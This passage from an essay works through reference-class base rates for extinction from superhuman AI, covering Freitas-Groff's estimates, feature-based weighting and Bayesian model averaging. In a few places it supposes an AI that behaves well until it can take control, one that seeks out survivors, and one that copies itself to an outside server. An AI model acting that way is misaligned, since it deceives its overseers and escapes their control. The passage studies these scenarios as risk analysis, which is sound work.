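These formulas also ignore everything else we know. Laplace applied his rule to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, then added that someone who understood how nature works would be far more confident. Freitas-Groff similarly expects his extinction rate for inventions to be too high, partly because it leaves out the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived, and he suggests treating it as an upper bound. His average across the three counts is 3.94%.

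Anyone who counts the human extinctions caused by past inventions will find zero, because nobody would have survived to record one. Freitas-Groff raises this problem for natural threats and thinks it matters less for recent, human-made ones. It applies in principle to old inventions too, though most do not seem to have come close to killing everyone.

### Threats, AI incidents and product recalls

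The class of known extinction threats includes asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Freitas-Groff gives two reasons for using it. First, people also claim that AI could kill everyone, and their case rests mostly on argument. Second, extinction is difficult to cause by any means, because almost everyone has to die at around the same time. A benchmark for extinction in general might therefore give roughly the right order of magnitude.

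The main reason to think the 0.0054% rate is too low is that an AI with goals might look for survivors, unlike an asteroid. But scientists have studied many of these threats in some detail, and someone who thinks the case for danger from AI is more speculative could argue for an even lower rate.

Unlike the species rates, these are estimates from models, and they don't all measure extinction. Several come from a report that also included permanent civilisational collapse. The asteroid figures are for impacts large enough to threaten a mass extinction, which some people might survive. The average also depends on how many very unlikely threats are on the list. Bioterrorism has a probability of 0.056% over fifty years, about ten times the class average. The list also includes the collapse of the vacuum of space, with a yearly probability of 1 in 10^660. Each such entry lowers the average but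 doesn't change the risk from bioterrorism.

For current AI systems, Freitas-Groff extrapolated from deaths in a public database of AI incidents to estimate the probability of an incident that kills eight billion people. He tried twelve combinations of statistical distribution and method of counting harm. Nine gave zero. The other three used a Pareto distribution, which allows for extremely large events, and gave yearly probabilities between 0.002% and 0.01%. The average of all twelve is 0.072% over fifty years, which comes entirely from those three. None of the twelve passed a test of whether the distribution fitted the data.

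He describes current AI as perhaps the second most natural class for superhuman AI, after past technologies, but says it is uninformative about extinction. Both claims seem right. The cases are clearly relevant, but at the time only a few dozen incidents at most had involved deaths. The resulting numbers are also strange. The risk of eight billion deaths per AI invention is about 640 times lower than the risk over fifty years, which he attributes to a fluke of the fitting. Even if the extrapolation were sound, it would describe systems much less capable than the ones people are worried about.

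There is plenty of data on product defects, but they resemble extinction less than the outcomes in any other class do. Manufacturers recalled 58.5% of car models within fifty years of production, and 8.2% for a fault that could kill someone. According to regulators' records, 1.35% of a group of new drugs left the market over safety problems. The estimated chance of dying from a defect in meat is much lower, at about 2 in 10 billion. Freitas-Groff averages these and similar figures to get 2.29%.

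Recall rates, death rates and extinction rates measure different outcomes. Recalls account for almost all of the 2.29%, and none of the death rates is above one in a million. Freitas-Groff keeps the recalls because some people think any serious defect in a superhuman AI would be catastrophic. That is a substantial claim about AI, and nothing in the record of cars or drugs supports it. Recall rates also rise when a society becomes more careful, so a high rate can be a sign of safety.

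### Errors, weights and later work

The inventory contains some numerical errors. For current AI systems, it lists a maximum fifty-year risk of 0.104% and a geometric mean of 0.139%, but a geometric mean cannot exceed the largest value it averages. Freitas-Groff probably multiplied the yearly averages by fifty but copied the maximum from his ten-year table. The highest yearly figure is 0.0104%, which would give a fifty-year maximum of 0.52%. The 0.072% average seems unaffected.

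Two other figures look wrong. The fifty-year average for species is 6.69% in his summary but 8.24% in the body. For the share of the economy that AI might control after fifty years, he reports an average of 30.5% from seven estimates, but the lowest estimate is 52.2%, and no weighted average can be lower than that. These mistakes do not change the broad picture, but they are a reason not to rely on the second decimal place.

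The weights are a bigger limitation, because Freitas-Groff chose them by intuition. He gave the most weight to species, then known threats, and much less to the other classes. He also weighted the entries within each class, so the 6.69% for species already includes his view of how much a 67% entry should count compared with a 0.93% one. He invites readers to change the weights in his spreadsheet, but someone who changes only the weights between classes will keep his weights within each class.

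No later inventory seems to have replaced Freitas-Groff's. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* pairs thirteen ways that superintelligent AI could go wrong with historical cases in which similar failures caused serious harm. These cases show that a type of failure can happen, but they cannot provide a base rate because the essay leaves out cases that went well. A commenter on the essay agrees that it should have included successful defences. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds no precedents or close analogies for calibrating estimates, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* similarly denies that any reference class exists. Freitas-Groff's rates are therefore the best available set for working through the method, despite their faults.

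### The five-class example

The five-class example uses the fifty-year averages from Freitas-Groff's summary. The high-rate variant changes only the species rate, to 67%. It reflects the view that humans are the only relevant newcomer, that large animals are the right victims to count, and that superhuman AI could do in fifty years what took humans millennia.

| Class | What the rate measures | Five-class example | High-rate variant |
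|---|---|---|---|
| New intelligent species | share of other species or genera lost after a newcomer arrives | 6.69% | 67% |
| Threatening inventions | chance of extinction, estimated from a record with none | 3.94% | 3.94% |
| Product defects | share of products with a serious defect, averaged with some risks of death | 2.29% | 2.29% |
| Current AI systems | chance of eight billion deaths, extrapolated from AI incidents | 0.072% | 0.072% |
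| Known extinction threats | average chance that a particular threat ends humanity | 0.0054% | 0.0054% |

In the high-rate variant, the species rate is more than 12,000 times the rate for known threats.

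## Weighting classes by the causal features they share with advanced AI

The five classes now have rates but no weights. Equal weights produce a prior of 2.6%, or 14.7% in the high-rate variant. But equal weights imply that a record of car recalls is as relevant to superhuman AI as the extinction of the mammoths, which few people believe. Nobody has used these classes to forecast many similar events, so there is no track record to show how far to trust each one. The weights have to come from judgment about what causes the outcome.

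A reference class deserves weight if, and only if, its cases share the features of advanced AI that would make extinction more or less likely. Current systems are also called AI, but that alone doesn't make them a useful reference class for the systems people worry about.

### Why counting similarities does not work

Philosophers have met this problem in judging analogies. An argument from analogy starts with features that a known case and a new case share, and concludes that the new case probably also has some further feature of the known case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued that other planets might well have inhabitants because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the earth does. A natural way to judge his argument is to count the similarities and subtract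 the differences.

Counting similarities goes wrong because many of them have nothing to do with the conclusion. "Is the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

A difference between two cases can even strengthen an argument from one to the other. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is now. But cold makes life harder, so the microbes are better evidence for life on Mars then than for life there today. Similarly, if an AI would look for survivors and an asteroid would not, the right response is to start with the rate from known extinction threats and raise it for AI. Reducing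 the weight of that class would only give the other classes more influence on the prior.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions. The shared features must be causally connected, in the known case, to the feature being inferred, and the new case must not lack anything essential to that connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these conditions too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and its crooked path, and suggested that metal points would attract lightning, as they do electricity. He was right, though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction.

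Paul Bartha's more recent account is built on two questions. Are the shared features clearly connected, causally or otherwise, to the outcome in the known case? Does the new case differ in some way that would break the connection? Bartha also wrote the encyclopedia entry that favors his account, so the entry is not independent support. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* objects that he does not show how to combine his criteria into a precise conclusion, and that they rely on ambiguous terms such as "relevant" and "critical". The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule exists, because he thinks some particular fact about the cases always justifies an analogy. If these critics are right, no formula will convert a list of shared features into a weight of 0.6. Bartha's two questions are still useful for deciding which features belong on the list.

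### Choosing features before classes

Statisticians have a similar idea. James Franklin's *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010) discusses a court that had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled through New York's JFK airport on seven earlier trips. The estimate came from the average amount found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport in the same period. Shonubi was also a bridge toll collector, but nobody thought toll collectors were the right reference class.

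Franklin considers a feature relevant if it is correlated with the outcome, so the ideal reference class is the set of cases that share all the relevant features. He was replying to Edward Cheng, who warns in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* that people can manipulate statistics if there is no principle for choosing classes. Cheng takes his principle from the statistical theory of model selection, but Franklin thinks it is simpler to select features.

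No other case shares all the relevant features of advanced AI. Franklin says that how to combine wider classes, which share only some of the features, is then an unsolved problem, and that if their rates conflict, any combination is unreliable even if it happens to be correct. People may end up arguing about which feature matters more. Nobody can measure how strongly each feature is correlated with AI catastrophe, so people judging the risk have to rely on what they already believe about causes. Franklin thinks such beliefs are often sound, but that people give too much weight to very rare disasters such as air crashes. He therefore wants a committee of experts or a cross-examining lawyer to test these beliefs.

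The weights therefore depend on a theory of how AI could cause a catastrophe. *Multitudinous outside views* argues that choosing a reference class requires some prior idea of similarity, so the outside view starts to look like "inside-views all the way down". This seems right. Someone who gives the species class a high weight because they expect AI to pursue goals has already used that argument, and should not use it again when updating the prior.

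### Structured analogies

There is some evidence that organising analogies improves forecasts. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to list past cases similar to a new conflict, rate each one's similarity, and match its outcome to a possible outcome of the new conflict. An administrator, rather than the experts, then derived the forecast from these answers.

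Across eight conflicts, experts using their unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Experts using structured analogies were right in 46% of their forecasts, and those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right in 60%. An earlier paper, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), compared 106 forecasts by unaided experts with 169 by novices and found that the experts did little better.

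An improvement from 32% to 46% is useful, but most of the forecasts were still wrong, and eight conflicts is a small sample. The 60% is harder to interpret because experts with relevant experience might have done better under any method. It is also the result that transfers least well to AI, because although an engineer may have direct experience of a product recall, nobody has experienced the arrival of a more intelligent species. Rating similarity separately from working out the forecast is the part of the procedure most worth copying.

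### Six features that could affect the danger

Unlike a faulty brake, something that pursues goals may compete for resources and resist attempts to stop it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives goal-directedness as the first premise of the usual argument for existential risk from superhuman AI, then lists holes in that argument. Reasons to expect goal-directed AI include its economic value and the possibility that training produces it unintentionally. Animals pursue goals, while cars and drugs do not. Known threats are mixed, since a bioterrorist has goals but an asteroid does not.

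The capability gap is how far a newcomer exceeds those at risk in its ability to plan and act. Only the species class has a large one. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and yet never controlled what happened to mice. A gap in intelligence is therefore not enough. It may need to pass some threshold, or humans may have prevailed for another reason, such as their ability to build on what earlier generations learned. The gap may not be necessary either. Freitas-Groff mentions that cyanobacteria, and later burrowing worms, may have caused mass extinctions without outwitting other species.

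Speed of spread matters because slow threats leave time to respond. People can copy software almost instantly, while humans took many thousands of years to spread around the world. Invasive mammals have spread faster than humans did. On Freitas-Groff's rough figures, introducing one mammal predator raises a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and introducing a herbivore does not raise it. Sudden arrival alone does not seem to cause extinctions on anything like the scale that humans have. Product defects also spread fast, since every car of one model can leave the factory with the same fault.

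People design AI and can try to make it safe, whereas mammoths could not influence what humans were like. Freitas-Groff gives this as a reason the species rate might be too high for AI, though he leans slightly towards thinking it is too low. Inventions, products and current AI systems are also made by the people they might harm.

Designers also need repeated chances to correct their mistakes. Car manufacturers discover defects after selling their cars and correct them through recalls. People disagree about whether developers of advanced AI will have similar chances. They can learn from early failures if those are small and visible, but if a system behaves well until it is able to take control, they could be unable to correct its first serious failure.

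The last feature is reversibility. Nobody can reverse an extinction, so here it means whether people can withdraw the dangerous thing after releasing it. Regulators can take a drug off the market, but a continent's large animals had no way to remove the humans who arrived there. Whether people could withdraw an AI system probably depends on how widely they have copied it and how much they rely on it.

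One plausible set of scores is:

| Feature | Advanced AI | Species | Inventions | Defects | Current AI | Known threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues goals | probably | yes | no | no | partly | partly |
| Large capability gap | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Spreads fast | probably | partly | partly | yes | yes | partly |
| Designed by those at risk | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | partly |
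| Repeated chances to correct | disputed | no | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Reversible once released | disputed | no | partly | yes | yes | no |

Counting matches is a poor way to set the weights, even when the features are relevant. Suppose a match is worth one point and a partial match half a point, with "probably" treated as yes. A pessimist who thinks people will be unable to correct or withdraw advanced AI gives the species class 4.5 points and product defects 2. An optimist who thinks people will be able to do both gives species 2.5 and defects 4. But if the weights are proportional to the points, their priors hardly differ, at 3.1% and 2.4%. Part of the reason is that the pessimist's second-highest score goes to known extinction threats, which have the lowest rate. A judge who thinks two of the features have most of the causal influence has to set the class weights to reflect that.

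### Two judges

Judge A thinks that goals and a capability gap make a newcomer dangerous, so A gives the species class a weight of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. Judge B thinks that design and correction matter most, so B gives inventions 0.4, defects 0.3, current AI 0.2, and species and known threats 0.05 each. Current AI has most of the features B cares about, but its rate comes from an extrapolation that fitted the data badly, which is a good reason not to give it more weight.

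The simplest way to combine the rates is arithmetic pooling, or taking their weighted average. If class *i* has weight *wᵢ* and rate *rᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1, the prior is

$$P = \sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

| Class | Rate | A's weight | Adds to A's prior | B's weight | Adds to B's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 6.69% | 0.6 | 4.01% | 0.05 | 0.33% |
| Inventions | 3.94% | 0.1 | 0.39% | 0.4 | 1.58% |
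| Defects | 2.29% | 0.1 | 0.23% | 0.3 | 0.69% |
| Current AI | 0.072% | 0.1 | 0.007% | 0.2 | 0.014% |
| Known threats | 0.0054% | 0.1 | 0.0005% | 0.05 | 0.0003% |
| **Prior** | | | **4.6%** | | **2.6%** |
| **Prior in the high-rate variant** | | | **40.8%** | | **5.6%** |

Judge A can appeal to Bartha's first question. Only the species class has a record of many extinctions following the arrival of something that pursued goals and was far more capable than its victims. Judge B can reply that inventions and products have caused no human extinctions, as one would expect if design and correction work. But about a quarter of B's prior comes from product defects, a class whose rate consists almost entirely of recalls rather than extinctions. If B counted only the risks of death in that class, the prior would fall to 1.9%.

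The judges have very different theories, and A gives the species class twelve times as much weight as B does, yet their priors differ by less than a factor of two. The species rate makes a much bigger difference. Raising it from 6.69% to 67% multiplies A's prior by almost nine and B's by about two. The weights also matter more at the higher rate, because the two priors then differ by a factor of seven.

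A low species rate reverses the order of the judges' priors. If both judges use 0.93%, the figure for an average primate genus, as the fifty-year rate, Judge A's prior is 1.2% and Judge B's is 2.3%, so the judge who gives the species class more weight has the lower prior. The rate chosen within a class can matter more than the weights between classes. The judges would do better to settle which newcomers belong in the species class before arguing about whether it deserves a weight of 0.6 or 0.05. Carlsmith's chimpanzee example is at least as relevant to that question as to the weight.

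### Duplicate classes

Anyone who starts from equal weights can change the prior by splitting a class, without learning anything new about AI. If someone splits species extinctions into those on continents and those on islands, each with the species rate of 6.69%, there are six classes and the species evidence has twice as much weight as any other. The prior rises from 2.6% to 3.3%, or from 14.7% to 23.4% in the high-rate variant. A sceptic could instead leave the species class undivided and split known threats into asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and engineered diseases. If each has the class average of 0.0054%, the prior falls from 2.6% to 1.6%.

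Freitas-Groff cuts the weights of largely redundant estimates proportionally. Similarly, Hall (1999) argues in *Correlation-based Feature Selection for Machine Learning* that a good set contains features that are highly correlated with the outcome but not with each other. Two reference classes that mostly repeat the same information should share one weight.

Most overlaps between classes are partial. Current AI systems are also inventions, and nuclear weapons are both an invention and a known threat. A rough test for duplicate classes is how much one would revise the rate for one class after learning that the rate for the other was wrong. If both rates would change by about the same amount, the classes are duplicates.

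The same problem occurs inside a class. Freitas-Groff's table of extinction rates for new species has 17 entries. Fourteen are based on extinctions caused by humans, with the rate either used directly or divided by a number of apes or primates, and the other three concern invasive mammals. Five of the fourteen start from the 15.9% of mammal species that could disappear within a century. Those five are not independent of the evidence from the loss of the mammoths, because humans are the newcomer in both cases.

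### Reference class tennis

Forecasters can get the number they want by splitting classes or by choosing a favourable one. *Inside/outside view* describes a dispute about this between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In one experiment, students who pictured how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Others expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. Hanson argues that people forecasting the distant future should look for similar cases instead of picturing what will happen. Yudkowsky replies that this leads to reference class tennis. Earlier Christmases are an obvious reference class for Christmas shopping, but the distant future has no obvious class.

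*The Outside View isn’t magic* recommends finding out why the cases in a reference class turned out as they did. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, schools rewarded for test scores can raise the scores without teaching children more, and they have a reason to because they gain from the higher scores. A central bank that aims to raise national output doesn't belong on a list of such failures, because no single shoe factory gains by falsifying its sales to influence the national figure. Someone who knew only the list, and not the cause of the failures, might still argue about whether the bank belonged on it.

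This is the best case for weighting by causal features, but many examples support the explanation of Goodhart's law. We have no comparably tested explanation of when newcomers wipe out those already there. Scoring AI on causal features can make a disagreement more specific without settling it.

Freitas-Groff thinks the tennis objection is informative but not very damaging. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the list at least shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low probability. For example, no weighting of the five classes can produce a prior above 6.69%, because that is the highest rate among them. Someone who starts from 10% must be using a higher species rate, a class that isn't on the list, or evidence about AI itself.

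The description of the new case can also favour one side. Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to what they called the "global warming alarm movement". The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". One difficulty is the name they gave the new case, which makes other alarms the natural comparisons. Describing it as a change in the climate would instead suggest comparing it with other changes in the climate. Similarly, describing the same event as "predictions of doom from AI" or "the arrival of something more capable than people" invites different reference classes.

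### The case against AI analogies

Matthew Barnett argues that people should largely stop relying on analogies about AI risk and debate the details directly. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* cites him on the danger of confusing analogies that explain an idea with analogies that support a conclusion. A comparison to cigarettes, used to explain an idea, can show a technological optimist that a product may do more harm than good without implying anything else about AI.

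Barnett mainly objects that people choose analogies selectively. They compare training an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which may seem friendly until it is strong enough to attack its owner. He asks why they don't compare it to raising a golden retriever. Such comparisons can show that an outcome is possible but not that it is likely, and they can give the impression of a detailed theory where none exists. He accepts analogies used as examples in a reference class, provided that someone has looked for all the relevant cases and not just the ones that suit their argument.

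Critics reply that nobody can think about an unprecedented technology without comparing it to something. Barnett's own picture, in which AI systems grow up inside human society and learn its concepts, sounds much like a description of children. Making the comparison explicit at least lets others see its assumptions. Critics also object to asking whether AI is more like one thing or another overall, because an analogy can be useful for one point but not another.

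Barnett is right that selection matters. Golden retrievers share a feature with AI that chimpanzees lack, since people bred them to suit themselves. But both animals are less capable planners than their owners, so neither has the capability gap that worries people about superhuman AI. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* compares AI with biological threats point by point and finds the differences more compelling than the similarities. That is a reason to give engineered diseases less weight, though they may still be informative about how hard it is to kill everyone.

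### Limiting motivated choice

Judges can take a few precautions that make it harder to pick weights to get the answer they want. They can agree on the features and score every class before they see the rates. They can ask people on both sides to nominate classes, and merge duplicates before assigning weights. They can also publish their scores so that others, perhaps Franklin's committee, could check whether they treat a feature the same way when it counts against their view. Green and Armstrong found that collaboration did not help in the conflict experiments, so a committee may be better at exposing a biased score than at finding the right one.

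Scoring first works best if the judges cannot guess the rates. Anyone who has followed the AI debate knows that the species class suggests a high risk and asteroids a low one, but they may not know whether the species rate will be 0.93% or 67%. Deciding in advance would help most here, so the judges should say whether gorillas and lemurs count as intelligent newcomers before they see how either answer changes the prior.

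## Averaging over classes with Bayesian model weights

Judges A and B chose their weights by deciding which features make a newcomer dangerous, without checking the weights against any outcomes. Bayesian model averaging is the standard statistical method for using outcomes to revise such weights. An analyst gives each model a starting weight, raises the weights of the models that made the observed data more probable, and averages the models' predictions using the new weights.

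Suppose the commuter moves to a town with an unfamiliar railway line. Trains run late 20% of the time on good lines and 40% of the time on bad ones. The commuter doesn't know which kind this line is, so they give each half the weight and expect a 30% chance of a delay. The first train is on time, which was 80% likely on a good line and 60% likely on a bad one. The weight on a good line rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, and the chance of a delay tomorrow falls to about 29%. After twenty mornings with four late trains, the weight on a good line would be 86%.

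The general formula for the prediction is

$$p(\Delta \mid y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\Delta \mid M_k, y)\; p(M_k \mid y)$$

Here Δ is the thing to predict, y is the observed data, K is the number of models and M_k is the k-th model. In the five-class example, Δ is an AI catastrophe and M_k is the hypothesis that the rate of class k applies to superhuman AI. The weight of each model after the data is

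$$p(M_k \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid M_k)\; p(M_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(y \mid M_j)\; p(M_j)}$$

where p(M_k) is the model's starting weight and j runs over all the models, so that the new weights add up to 1. The remaining term, p(y | M_k), is the marginal likelihood, or the probability of the data if the model is true:

$$p(y \mid M_k) = \int p(y \mid \theta_k, M_k)\; p(\theta_k \mid M_k)\; d\theta_k$$

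The symbol θ_k stands for what the model leaves uncertain, here the exact rate for the class. The integral averages the probability of the data over the possible rates, giving more weight to the more plausible ones.

Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) warn in *Bayesian model averaging*, the standard tutorial, that analysts who pick one model and ignore the rest become overconfident. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) points out that picking one model amounts to giving it all the weight. Users of model averaging normally start with equal weights instead. A player of reference class tennis makes the same mistake as the analysts by picking one reference class and ignoring the others.

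Averaging tends to improve predictions, though not always by much. In a systematic review, Fragoso and Louzada (2015) report that it does better than a single model on a logarithmic score, which rewards forecasters for giving a high probability to what happened. In one of the tutorial's examples, which sorted patients with a liver disease by their risk of death, 81% of those whom model averaging classed as high-risk died, compared with 75% and 72% for two single-model methods. A commentator published alongside the tutorial noted that each figure had a margin of 5 or 6 points and called the result "hardly a rousing victory". Those predictions could also be checked against recorded deaths, whereas there are no past AI catastrophes against which to check a prior.

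### Rival hypotheses or samples of one rate

Model averaging treats the classes as rival hypotheses. For example, AI may be like a new species or like a defective product, and we don't know which. An alternative is to treat the classes as related samples that are all evidence about a common underlying rate. This is usually done with a hierarchical model, which pulls the separate rates towards a common centre.

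Work with the logarithm of the odds, since the rates are so far apart. Let x_k be the log odds estimated for class k and ℓ_k their true value. A simple hierarchical model is

$$\ell_k \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad x_k \sim N(\ell_k, \sigma^2)$$

where N(·, ·) is a bell curve with a given mean and variance, μ is the common centre, τ² measures how much the classes really differ, and σ² measures the error in each estimate. The best estimate for a class is then

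$$\hat{\ell}_k = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x_k - \mu)$$

This has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's correction for the editor's sales forecast, with the real share of the variation in place of ρ.

The five classes give ten-year rates of 16.5% (species), 3.63% (inventions), 2.29% (defects), 0.0144% (current AI) and 0.0011% (known threats). Averaged in log-odds, these give 0.31%. If half of the variation between the classes is error, each estimate moves halfway to that average in log-odds, so the one for species falls from 16.5% to 2.4% and the one for known threats rises from 0.0011% to 0.018%.

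Superhuman AI then counts as one more draw from the same bell curve, and its probability of catastrophe is the average over all the rates it might have:

| Share of the variation between classes that is real | Ten-year probability for AI |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31% |
| Half | 4.7% |
| All | about 10% |

Model averaging with equal weights gives 4.5%. The hierarchical answer can be much lower than that or about twice as high, depending on how much of the disagreement between classes is real. It can exceed the average because a bell curve wide enough to cover these five rates also gives some probability to rates well above 16.5%. These figures assume that the centre and the total variation are known, but five classes are far too few to estimate either well.

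The hierarchical reading suits cases of the same kind. It is reasonable for the nine categories of threatening inventions, because learning that one category was safer than expected would be some evidence about the others. It suits the five classes less well because their rates measure different outcomes. The rate of car recalls, for example, isn't a noisy measurement of the risk from asteroids. The simple version also treats the classes as interchangeable, so it ignores the judges' assessments of which ones resemble AI.

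In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), Yao, Vehtari and colleagues say that the ideal is to build one larger model that contains all the candidates as special cases, but that this can take a lot of effort. For AI, it would require a theory of how goals, capability and the chance to correct mistakes combine to produce a risk. Without such a theory, averaging over rival hypotheses is the more natural choice. It also matches how people argue, since someone who compares AI to a new species usually means that the comparison with product defects is wrong.

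### Ten years without a catastrophe

Suppose superhuman AI arrives and ten years pass without a catastrophe. The test works best if one class has a high rate, so the example uses the ten-year maximum for species and the class averages for the others. The species maximum of 16.5% is the share of large-animal genera that disappeared, 67%, multiplied by 24.7%, which is Freitas-Groff's estimate of the chance that within ten years AI will have done as much computation as humans had when those animals died out. He does not adjust the rate for product defects, which is 2.29% over both ten and fifty years.

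With one survived decade as the data, the marginal likelihood is simply one minus the class's average rate:

| Class | Ten-year rate | Probability of surviving | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 16.5% | 83.5% | 20% | 17.5% |
| Inventions | 3.63% | 96.4% | 20% | 20.2% |
| Defects | 2.29% | 97.7% | 20% | 20.5% |
| Current AI | 0.0144% | 99.99% | 20% | 20.9% |
| Known threats | 0.0011% | 99.999% | 20% | 20.9% |

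The species class loses only 2.5 points, and the average risk for the following decade falls from 4.5% to 4.1%. With the average ten-year rate for species in Freitas-Groff's summary, 1.64%, the weight would still round to 20%. (The body of his document has 1.98%, which makes no difference here.)

Survival is weak evidence because it was likely under every hypothesis. Even the known-threats class, which has the lowest rate, made survival only 1.2 times as probable as the species class did. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, though nobody would be left to update on it, because the species class makes it about 15,000 times as probable as the known-threats class does.

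The ten years have not started either, because the rates apply only after superhuman AI arrives. The years people have already spent with weaker systems don't count. Someone who thinks current systems are close enough to superhuman could start the ten years now, but very little of that time would have passed. Our survival of past inventions is not a substitute, because it was already used to set the rate for that class.

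The selection effect that complicates the record of past inventions applies here too, since people can only observe a record in which they survived. On one view, we should ask how likely observers are to find such a record, given that they exist. That probability is 100% on every hypothesis, so the weights stay at 20%.

The opposite view is that survival is still evidence about the risk. A patient who wakes after an operation could not have observed any other outcome, but waking up is surely some evidence that the operation wasn't very dangerous. This view seems right when people write down their probabilities before the decade begins. After ten years, though, the dispute only affects whether the species class should have a weight of 17.5% or 20%. It would matter much more after several centuries, and it matters less for outcomes such as permanent disempowerment, which leave people alive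 to record them.

### Why the average risk falls as survival continues

The five classes and their weights form a mixture prior. The average yearly risk of a mixture falls the longer people survive, even if the risk under each hypothesis stays constant. For example, if a shop stocks light bulbs from a good factory and a bad one, the bulbs still working after a year come mostly from the good factory, so a smaller share of them fails in the second year than in the first, even though no individual bulb has improved.

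Let h_k be the yearly risk if class k is right, w_k its starting weight and t the number of years survived. The average risk in the next year is

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, h_k\, (1-h_k)^t}{\sum_k w_k\, (1-h_k)^t}$$

If each class keeps its ten-year rate in every later decade, spread evenly over the years, then starting from equal weights gives:

| Years survived | Weight of the species class | Average yearly risk |
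|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.48% |
| 10 | 17.5% | 0.43% |
| 50 | 9.8% | 0.30% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 0.20% |

The earlier formula for converting a ten-year risk into a fifty-year one assumes a constant yearly risk, which is true here of each class but not of their average. The correct fifty-year risk for the mixture is 17.5%, found by converting each class separately and then averaging. Converting the average ten-year risk of 4.5% directly gives 20.5%, which is too high.

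The average can fall without the world becoming safer. If the species class is right, the yearly risk is still 1.8% after a century. The constant rates are also an assumption. If developers keep building more capable systems, the danger could grow each year, and a first decade without a catastrophe would then be weak evidence about the risk in the fifth.

How fast the average falls also depends on how certain someone is about the rate within a class. One person might be sure that the species rate is 16.5% per decade, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 33% or zero. Both expect the same risk in the first decade. But the first person sees about a 16% chance of surviving a century and the second sees about 51%, so a quiet century counts heavily against the species class only for the first. Yao and colleagues warn about a similar sensitivity in ordinary statistics, where making an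 already vague prior ten times wider can leave a model's estimates almost unchanged while cutting the model's weight by a factor of about ten.

### Near-misses and smaller incidents

Near-misses and smaller accidents happen more often than catastrophes, so they could move the weights faster. But the class rates are for extinction, so updating on near-misses requires an assumption about how many occur for each catastrophe.

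Suppose there are ten, and that they occur independently. We would then expect 1.65 near-misses in the first ten years under the species class and about 0.0001 under the known-threats class. If none occurs, the weight on the species class falls from 20% to 5%, a much bigger change than survival alone produces. If one occurs, the weight rises to 42%.

Now suppose there are a thousand near-misses for each catastrophe. The species class leads us to expect 165 of them in ten years, so seeing only one is strong evidence that the class is wrong. The table shows the effect of the same single near-miss under each assumption, leaving out the small effect of survival itself:

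| Near-misses per catastrophe | Species | Inventions and defects | Current AI and known threats | Average ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 58% | 0.2% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% | 0.013% |

One person would treat the event as an alarming sign, and the other as proof that the danger is tiny. Nobody knows which ratio is closer to the truth, because finding out would take a record of both catastrophes and near-misses. People would also have to agree on what counts as a near-miss. An AI system that copies itself to an outside server and then does nothing could be a near-miss or an ordinary security failure, depending on what one thinks it would have done next.

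Accidents that kill a few people need a different link, a claim about how the frequency of harm falls as its size grows. Freitas-Groff's estimates show how fragile that link is. In the incident database he used, "critical" incidents are those in which AI killed or nearly killed many people, or caused or nearly caused serious national or global disruption. He estimated the chance that such an incident would kill eight billion people. Among the fits that allow for extreme events, counting only deaths that AI caused directly gave about one in 205 million. Including indirect deaths gave one in 3 million, and also including people whom AI helped to repress gave one in 76,000.

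The choice of which victims to count changed the link by a factor of almost 2,700. The frequency of critical incidents is also uncertain. The database lists a critical incident for 0.03% of all AI companies founded since 1982 but for 11% of the major ones, and either group could be the right comparison for a future developer of superhuman AI. Smaller incidents are worth recording, but their value as evidence about extinction depends on the assumed link, and people who disagree about the danger will probably disagree about the link too.

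### When none of the classes is right

Bayesian model averaging works best when one of the models on the analyst's list is true and the analyst doesn't know which. Statisticians call this the M-closed case. In the M-open case, the true model is not on the list and the analyst cannot write it down. Estimating AI risk is clearly an M-open problem, since nobody thinks the risk must exactly equal the rate for inventions or any other rate on the list.

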